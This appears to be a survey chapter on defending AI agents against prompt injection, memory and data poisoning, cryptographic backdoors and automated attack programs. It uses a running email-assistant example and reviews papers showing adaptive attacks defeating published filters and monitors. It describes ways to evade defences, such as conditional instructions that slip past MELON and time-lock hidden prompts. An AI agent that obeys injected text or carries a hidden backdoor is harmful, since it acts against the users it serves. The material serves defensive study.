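# Securing AI agents against automated and AI-driven attackers

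## AI agents, their attackers and the two points of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send mail, edit files, run code or pay bills. Much of its work is reading text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Anyone who can add text to these sources can try to steer the agent. Other attackers tamper with the model's training data. Many people still write these attacks by hand, but attackers can now also use programs and language models to write and test them in bulk.

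### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment that the tools reach. Some tools only fetch information, for instance by searching or opening a file, while others change something, say by sending an email or running a command.

Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model produces text that either answers the user or names a tool and the values to pass to it. If the text names a tool, the software calls it, appends the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Larger systems may use one model to plan and another to act, but tool results still come back as text.

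An email assistant might have access to its user's inbox, a contact list and a payment tool. The user asks it to go through the morning's mail and pay whatever is due. One of the messages it fetches is from a stranger and contains an instruction to transfer money to an account. The model's input now contains both the user's request and the stranger's instruction as text.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions sharing one channel. Databases once had a similar flaw, which allowed SQL injection: attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,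 a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark a passage as data, or train the model to give it less authority, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish data from instructions. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that a less privileged party can manipulate into using them.

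Even a clean separation of data from instructions would not settle which requests an agent should follow, because that depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That request is text to summarise if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate order if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The email assistant has a harder case, since every honest invoice is a request for money from somebody else, and the user did ask it to pay invoices. The stranger's request is an attack because the user would not have authorised it, and the wording of the email may give no hint of that.

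### Where attacks enter

Some attacks arrive in the user's own prompt. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The email assistant's user is unlikely to attack it, because it works with the user's own privileges and the user gains nothing by tricking it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a similar assistant for email and calendars. By contrast, a user of a shop's customer-service agent may try to trick it into giving an undeserved discount or another customer's order. Trusted users can also paste in hostile text by accident.

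The second way in is through content that the agent reads at run time. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it sits in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. The stranger's email is an example, and sending it costs almost nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that such a sender might want to extract confidential information, send mail in the victim's name, or delete or hide messages the victim ought to see. Chang and colleagues add that an attacker can split an instruction across several documents, each harmless alone, or make it conditional. An instruction that applies only when the user asks to pay an invoice will do nothing during a test that asks for a summary. Kim and colleagues note that attackers can also hide instructions in the names and descriptions of third-party tools, and that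 an attack may contain no instruction at all. For example, an otherwise ordinary invoice could contain a false account number.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions gives attackers a third opening, memory poisoning, which means planting false facts or instructions in those notes. Suppose the stranger's email leads the assistant to record that a regular supplier has changed banks. A week later the user asks it to pay the supplier, and it pays the attacker, even though that day's input contains no hostile message. Chang and colleagues observe that restrictions on untrusted sources can fail here, because the planted note may return as trusted guidance. Surveys differ on who can do this. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to attackers who already have access to the agent's internals, and call that position powerful but less practical. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026)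 instead starts from outside content, including emails, calendar entries and web pages, which a stranger can supply without inside access. It checks first whether the agent stores the planted text and then whether a later request recalls it.

The last entry point is the training data. Data poisoning means planting examples there so that the trained model misbehaves, and a backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the model encounters a trigger the attacker chose. NIST describes one practical route. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. To use a backdoor, the attacker must first get the examples into the training data and later get the trigger in front of the finished model. For the email assistant, the trigger could be an innocent-looking phrase in a message, and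 the months between the two steps would make the cause hard to find.

### Kinds of attacker and levels of access

The simplest attacker copies a text from a list and sends it unchanged to every target. Researchers call this a static attack because it takes no account of the defence. A human attacker who adapts reads what the agent did, guesses what stopped the attempt, and rewrites the text.

A search program automates the rewriting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop common to such methods, which propose candidate texts, score each by how close it comes to the goal, keep the best and update how they propose new ones. One well-known program, GCG, uses gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in the input would shift the model's output. The paper reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to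 tune a 20-token suffix. TAP, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares with GCG, needs no gradients. It uses a second language model to suggest rewordings and pursues the promising ones.

An attacker can also train a model to write attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) and *PISmith* (2026) both do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when an attack works and adjusts its weights accordingly. The training is expensive, but the trained model can then write attacks on new targets. Finally, the attacker may itself be an autonomous agent that runs in a loop and has its own tools. It could send the email, watch for a reply, try a web page if email fails, and write its own search program, without a person deciding each step.

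Automation and adaptation are separate. An attack is adaptive if a person or program designs or revises it using knowledge of the defence or how it responds. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run a stock search program on a small budget, without adjusting it for the defence, and treat the result as a serious test. Their own adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences they tried.

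How well any of these methods works depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the following levels:

- **White-box access**: the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this.
- **Black-box access with scores**: the attacker can send any input and gets back the output together with the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. A near miss then shows up as a slightly higher number, which gives a search program something to climb.
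- **Black-box access with output only**: the attacker sees the final text or action and nothing else.

NIST adds the term "gray-box" for partial knowledge. The stranger who writes to the email assistant has less than output-only access during the attack, because the answer goes to the user and the stranger learns only whether the money arrives. But the stranger may be able to subscribe to the same product beforehand and practice on a private copy for weeks. For this reason, limited access during the attack is weak protection, and security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design.

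### Attack success rate and utility

Most laboratory results on agents consist of two kinds of number, whose usual definitions come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker's goals, such as diverting money. Pairing each task with each goal in the same simulated setting gives 629 security cases.

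The attack success rate is the share of test cases with an attack in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it both without an attack (benign utility) and during one. A program checks the outcome by inspecting the simulated inbox or bank account. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with the attacker's values, so that a legitimate query to the same database is not counted as theft.

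The number of tries matters as much as the success rate. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of N tries would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 5% rate would become 40% after ten tries. Real tries are not independent. *PISmith* reports 49% success against one defence with one try and 71% with ten, where independence would predict almost 100%, so some cases evidently resist repeated tries. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without the number of tries, and no formula can convert the rate for one number of tries into the rate for another.

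A low attack success rate doesn't mean much by itself, because an assistant that refuses every request would stop every attack but do no useful work. *CT0* (2026), a paper on small models for security work, tested guards, which are second models that screen what the agent reads or does. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 in 64 attempts, but completed tasks also fell, from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a different guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The sample is small and the attack texts were fixed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either guard would perform against a determined attacker. It does show that two defences with similar attack success rates can differ widely in how many tasks the agent completes. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter stopped every static attack but reduced utility by 35 points, and an automated attacker still got through.

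High utility alone is equally uninformative, since an undefended agent may do every task it is given, including the attacker's. Papers also define "utility under attack" differently. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as the share of security cases in which the agent does the user's task without harmful side effects, so a higher value is better. *Learning to Inject* gives a full score when the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, so a high value can describe the most dangerous outcome, in which the agent pays the user's bill and carries out the theft without the user noticing.

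### Controlling actions and controlling training data

The defenders can control what the agent is allowed to do and what its model learns from, but the owner of the email assistant cannot control what strangers write.

Action control uses ordinary software outside the model to enforce rules about which tools an agent may call and with what data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a strict principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. David C relays a simpler version, that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. In the email assistant, the software might block payments after the model has opened outside mail, or allow them only to accounts already on the contact list. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises the attack. They also make the assistant less flexible,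 because the user may have a good reason to pay a new plumber. Asking the user to confirm each payment restores some flexibility, but a tired user may approve whatever appears.

Developers control training data by trying to keep poisoned examples out and by putting useful ones in. Adversarial training adds useful examples by showing a model attacks together with the behaviour it should have shown, and developers can train the models that act as filters in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard these methods as heuristics that make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. But rules on actions leave gaps that only a better model can narrow. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a rule on payments won't stop a stranger's message from distorting the summary. If the user has approved an email to a colleague, hostile text may still alter what the email contains.

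Both kinds of control raise questions of fairness, because their errors affect some people more than others. A rule that trusts only the contact list delays suppliers who are not yet on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that confirming an action is harder by voice than on a screen, which puts more of the burden on people who cannot use a screen. According to Chang and colleagues, a reviewer's ability to spot an injection depends partly on which languages the reviewer knows. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) observes that published filters are trained and evaluated mainly on English. In hate speech detection, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found that a small guard model missed 15% of implicit hate speech in English and 72% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Prompt injection is a different problem, but its filters also learn from labelled examples, so they are likely to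 give worse protection in languages with few examples. A false positive, meaning harmless content or a legitimate action that a security measure blocks, causes a different harm by shutting out someone who did nothing wrong.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the security of AI agents rest on very different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it no longer applies when the real system violates them. Laboratory experiments let researchers hold the tasks and the model constant while they vary the attacker or the defence. A successful attack in an experiment proves that a weakness exists, but if the attack fails, a different attacker, or the same one with a larger budget, might still find one.

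Tests of released agents cover the whole product, including any filters and rules its developer has added. Outsiders often cannot tell which layer stopped an attack, and an update can make the result obsolete. Field observations show that someone used a method against a real target. They are a poor basis for estimating how often the method works, because victims miss some attacks and companies do not disclose every attack they detect.

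Fairness measurements compare error rates between groups of people or languages, and need enough labelled cases from each to separate a real gap from chance. Legal texts and standards set out developers' obligations and to whom they apply. Only a test can show whether a measure that meets those obligations would have stopped the stranger's payment.

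## What mathematical results say about defence

### The game between defender and attacker

The defence problem can take the form of a game with two moves. The defender chooses a defence d from the set D of defences it can afford. The attacker studies d and chooses an attack a from a set A. The loss L(d, a) is the damage the attack does plus the value of the legitimate work that the defence prevents. The defender's goal is to reach

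min over d in D of [ max over a in A of L(d, a) ],

which is the smallest loss it can guarantee when the attacker makes the best possible reply.

The defender's loss can depend on who moves first. Suppose the owner of the email assistant can screen either incoming mail or web pages, but not both, and the loss is 1 if an attack arrives unscreened and 0 otherwise. If the attacker had to commit first, the owner would screen the channel the attacker had chosen and lose nothing. When the owner commits first, the attacker uses the other channel and the loss is 1. In any such game, each side does at least as well by moving second as by moving first. The owner could reduce the expected loss to 1/2 by tossing a coin every morning to choose the channel, but only as long as the attacker can't find out the result.

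Defenders of real products nearly always move first, because a product stays on sale for months while attackers study it. A test with one fixed attack a₀ measures L(d, a₀), which is a lower bound on the loss the best attacker could cause. Stronger attacks raise that bound, but no number of failed attacks gives an upper bound, which requires a proof that covers all of A. Cryptographers usually limit A to attackers with feasible computing power, as Nasr and colleagues note, and then prove something about all of them.

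Training a defence on the minimax objective does not produce such a proof. Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injection, was trained on an objective of this form, and Nasr and colleagues still got past it in every case they tried, probably because the maximum in the training objective ran only over attacks that the developers' search could find.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even when p is very low, this probability becomes high after enough attempts. With p at 1% and k at 250, it is about 92%. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A defence that cuts p by a factor of ten therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same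 chance of success, which is a serious obstacle for a person typing but a minor one for a program.

Real attempts are not independent, and some of the reasons for this make the formula too pessimistic. One is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over tasks, and attempts work 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. After 250 attempts at each task, the attacker has succeeded on 10% of the tasks and will not succeed on any others. Resending the same text to a model that runs without randomness doesn't help the attacker either, since the output will be the same. The defender can also cap k by closing an account after a few failures, although this does little against an attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the product.

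The formula holds p fixed, but an adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next text, which raises the chance of success. If p rises from 1% to 2% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success within 250 attempts goes from 92% to 99%. The search program that Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors learned in this way from each detector's confidence score.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If a stranger sends one email to 250 users of the same assistant and p is 1%, the expected number of victims is 2.5 whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the users all rely on the same model, so the email may work on a large share of them or on nobody. The chance of at least one victim is then lower than the 92% that independence would give, but the worst case is much worse.

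### Limits on filters

Many developers put a filter in front of the model to catch hostile text, or behind it to catch harmful output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave two arguments that a filter which judges text by its meaning can't be complete. They start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that has to recognise malware in any code it is shown faces this problem. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

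The second argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose the model will apply any reversible encoding that its user describes, and the user can decode the result. Any harmless-looking output might then be an encoded harmful one. A filter without access to the user's encoding must therefore either allow all outputs or block them all.

This argument assumes that the model follows encoding instructions without error. Language models do make such errors, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter may not. For agents, the assumption that the recipient knows the code matters more. A payment tool does not decode its input, so to move money, a hijacked email assistant must at some point submit an account number in the form the bank accepts, and an ordinary rule can check it there. But the assistant could leak a confidential file by encoding it and emailing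 it to the attacker, who knows the code. The argument is therefore much stronger against filters on outgoing data than against checks on actions.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for filters on inputs. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are calculations that are quick to set and slow to solve. In the standard puzzle, the setter multiplies two secret primes to get n and publishes n and a number r. The setter then asks for the result of starting with r and squaring t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver has to do the squarings one after another.

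The setter knows the primes and so has a shortcut. If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. This is 2 raised to the power 2^10, or 1,024, modulo 77. The setter can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2^4 is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

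Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide an instruction in an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key, then packs the puzzle and the encrypted text into a string of bits that looks random.
2. A language model that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose between likely next words. The attacker supplies the prepared string instead, and the resulting prompt reads like any other.
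3. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can do barely better than chance at telling this prompt from an innocent one, so it can stop the attack only by blocking innocent prompts too. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter that runs for longer than the model fails, as long as its running time stays within what cryptographers consider feasible. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, where the hidden content takes effect in the outside world. Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them may also fail, because a sufficiently robust watermark can carry the hidden signal through the filter's edits.

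These results prove that a model exists for which no fast filter works. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, since it has to contain the decoding procedure. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason for caution, but it gives no estimate of how often a particular filter fails on a particular product. The filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated failed for simpler reasons. Many of the successful attack texts read like routine office procedure, and a detector could not have blocked them without also blocking much legitimate mail.

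A buyer can conclude that no supplier can guarantee a fast filter that works for every model. Ball and colleagues go further, concluding that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Even if they are right about filters, their conclusion doesn't rule out controlling the agent's actions. Designs that separate untrusted data from control decisions can give guarantees without classifying the email as safe or malicious.

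### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The model itself may come from someone untrustworthy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it. The bank may test the classifier as much as it likes before accepting it.

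Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a routine to the classifier that treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the normal decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing the backdoor in use wouldn't help, because a signature on one application is not valid for another. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as does most of cryptography. The bank might still notice the checking routine by reading the classifier's weights, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it.

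The second construction survives that inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even with the weights and the training data, the bank could detect the tampering only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. Adding the same secret pattern to any application activates the backdoor, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the pattern and reuse it.

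More training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can convert any network into a somewhat larger one that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They prefer remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. A bank that hires a company to train a classifier could demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, including choosing random numbers honestly. The bank could also add random noise to several copies of each application and average the classifier's answers. Averaging works only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, but too much noise ruins the classifier.

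Tests alone can't assure a buyer that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. In both constructions, the attacker controls either the training run or the finished model, so these results don't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor that tests miss. Someone who can only slip examples into a training set has much less power.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalises that difference in a theorem. It assumes that the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work on new triggers, the model has to learn the rule from those examples during training. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

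Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 10,000 poisoned triggers and inputs made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position among the 16 numbers, attacker and defender both learned it with 85% to 94% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16, both stayed at about 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

The theorem assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has a representative sample of triggers. An owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such sample. Kaneko's result concerns working out the rule from examples, and detecting that a backdoor exists remains an open problem. The theorem also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

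### A vote that limits the effect of poisoning

A defender can also accept that some training examples may be bad and limit the harm they do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k shares and train a separate classifier on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a share based only on its content, so adding an example doesn't move the others. The classifiers then vote on each new input. An inserted or deleted example can change at most one vote, because it affects only one share.

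Suppose 11 classifiers vote 8 to 3 that an invoice is fraudulent. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, so two can narrow the result to 6–5 but not reverse it. A third could make it 5–6. The certificate for this invoice is therefore two examples. In general, it is half the gap between the winner and the runner-up, rounded down, with a small correction when the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The owner doesn't have to know which examples are bad, or whether any are.

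The certificate can never exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many classifiers, which leaves less data for each. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column below gives how many examples can be inserted or deleted with half of the test images still certain to get the correct label.

| Training set | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
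|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Nine examples out of 50,000 is a small margin, and on the harder task adding classifiers made the guarantee worse. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then train on all the images with the labels removed. With 1,000 classifiers, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy. Large improvements on the general method may not be possible. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, the general method with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best achievable robustness.

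*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't extend to prompt injection, where the attacker changes what the model reads after training. It also doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct, only that overturning it would take a certain number of changes. An attacker who buys an expired web domain and fills it with thousands of examples could make far more changes than any certificate in the table covers.

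The method suits a small classifier, such as a filter for the email assistant, better than the assistant's own model. The proof covers choices between fixed labels, whereas the assistant writes free text, and few developers could afford to train a large language model hundreds of times on separate shares of the data. Splitting the data may also harm some users more than others. If a training set contains 200 fraudulent emails in Hindi and the owner splits the set among 50 classifiers, each learns from only about four of those emails.

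## Laboratory tests of automated attackers

Few defences for AI agents have been proven secure, so researchers mostly test them by attacking the agents they protect. For a long time, researchers usually used a fixed list of attack texts. They now build automated attackers that write their own texts, see how the agent responds, and try again.

### From jailbreaks to tool calls

The first automated attacks of this kind were jailbreaks of chatbots. GCG (2023) adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string to make the chatbot more likely to open with a compliant phrase, such as "Sure, I can help". At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make that phrase more likely, tests hundreds of them, and keeps the best. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

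PAIR and TAP use a second language model instead of gradients to find attack prompts. In PAIR, this attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply, and rewrites the prompt if the target refused. TAP develops several prompts at once. At each step, the attacker model writes variations on every remaining prompt, a judge model scores the target's replies, and the program keeps only the prompts whose replies scored highest.

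These methods do worse against agents, which *Learning to Inject* attributes to a difference in goals. A jailbreak needs only general compliance, but stealing money through the email assistant requires getting it to call the payment tool with the right account number and amount. A program searching for a jailbreak can track small increases in the probability of "Sure" from one attempt to the next. When the goal is a specific tool call, nearly every early attempt scores zero, so the scores don't show which failures were close.

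Aiming GCG at the exact tool call doesn't help much, because tool calls are long and a small error breaks them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* got better results by aiming for a sentence in which the agent promises to carry out the action. But an agent that makes this promise may not carry it out. In the paper's test of TAP against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the judge model scored each attack by how willing the agent seemed, and only 52% of the attacks that the judge passed worked.

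In *PISmith*, full tasks were harder to attack than single decisions. Its attack model succeeded on the first try against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano in 95% of cases on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests a single decision, and in 24% of cases on AgentDojo, where the agent has to work through a whole task.

AgentDojo has become the standard test bed for this work, but it can make cautious models look more secure than they are because it is designed for agents that act at once. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, and *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so consistently. The attack then fails because no user is there to answer, but in real use someone might answer and approve a payment the attacker requested.

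### Four ways to run the attack loop

Nasr and colleagues ran their loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating in four forms.

In the gradient form, the program proposes token swaps, scores each by how likely it makes the target phrase, and writes the best one into the string. Nasr and colleagues consider this form unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can shift the output unpredictably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* offers some support for this view. It compared ordinary GCG with a version that chose its swaps at random, and the random version did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time against 25% for ordinary GCG. The gradients seem to have contributed little on these tasks.

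The reinforcement learning form trains the attack model itself. In each session, the model writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The best of the five scores is the session's result. The program runs 32 sessions on each case, then adjusts the model's weights to make the approaches that scored well more likely.

The search version improves a pool of attack texts without changing the attack model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. The program runs each against the agent, and a critic model grades the outcome from 1 to 10. The program then sorts the most successful texts into categories by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps the best in each, so that variants of one early success don't fill the pool. The method builds on software that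 other researchers use to discover better algorithms.

In the manual version, a person does all four steps. In one contest, participants entered a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and then rewrote the text.

Any automated attack depends on its score, and an attacker can find ways to raise the score without achieving the goal. In a test of StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the attacker had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attack model repeated the phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

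### Twelve published defences

They tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attack succeeded. The search attack, which they used against all the agent defences, was limited to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
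|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
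| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out hostile text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. MELON's two figures can be compared to see how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise what it read, and flags an attack if the agent still makes the same tool calls. An attacker who knew this could write a conditional instruction that took effect during the user's real task but not during a summary.

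In the best-known result, attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% under AgentDojo's static attack to above 95% under the search attack. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack, which succeeded 30% of the time without a defence and 28% with Spotlighting. A test on MetaSecAlign alone would have credited Spotlighting with resistance that came mostly from the model.

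GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of undefended cases. Prompt Sandwiching lowered that to 69% and Spotlighting to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that running more searches in parallel would raise these rates, but they didn't test it. The claim is plausible because their results varied a lot from run to run.

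The filters also interfered with ordinary work. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter this strict would block many legitimate invoices, and the search attack still got past it in most cases.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. With these designs, the attack would certainly have failed in most of their test cases, because the injected text could not have added an action to the plan. These designs also limit the tasks an agent can do. The results of the 12 tests are therefore evidence against relying on prompts, filters and training alone, but they do not show how well limits on actions work.

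### The human contest

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a user's task from AgentDojo with an attacker's goal, and some also included a defence. The participants succeeded in every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people and the search attack directly in 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search found no tactics new to the researchers. On this evidence, a program could match a good human attacker in 2025, and the crowd did better largely because it had so many people.

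Most submissions failed. On one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% succeeded. On GPT-5 behind Protect AI's filter, the success rate rounded to zero, although at least one person succeeded. Rates this low are still a problem for a company that receives millions of messages, but they may be an acceptable risk for one person with one inbox if people are writing the attacks by hand.

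### What a small budget buys

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. An owner of an email assistant may reasonably ask instead how much an attack costs.

The search needs few queries against some models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it succeeded in 99% of cases, and in about half of all cases it succeeded within 14 queries. GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting was much harder to attack. The median successful search took 73 queries, and an attacker who stopped at that point would have succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. With MELON instead of Spotlighting, the median for GPT-5 Mini was 110 queries.

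A budget of 100 queries is larger than it sounds because each query is a complete run of the agent, after which the attacker sees what the agent did. A stranger could get this feedback only by practising on a private copy of the product. A small budget protects an owner mainly against opportunists who won't do this. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such attackers.

### Training a model to attack

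A search starts from scratch on each new case, whereas an attacker can reuse a trained model. The usual training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The attack model writes a group of texts for the same case, each text i earns a reward Rᵢ, and the program computes

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

It then makes texts with a positive A more likely and texts with a negative A less likely. If one text in eight succeeds, its A is large and positive. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing. Against a well-defended agent, all eight texts fail in nearly every early group.

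RL-Hammer, a 2025 method from Wen and colleagues, gets around this by training against an undefended model alongside the defended one, so that some attacks succeed from the start. AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, has a second model compare each new text with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is better. Its reward is

R = α · (attacker's goal reached) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (probability of being better),

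where α, β and γ are weights. Two failed texts can now earn different rewards, so the attack model can learn before it has ever succeeded. AutoInject uses a small attack model of 1.5 billion parameters and allows 260 queries per case.

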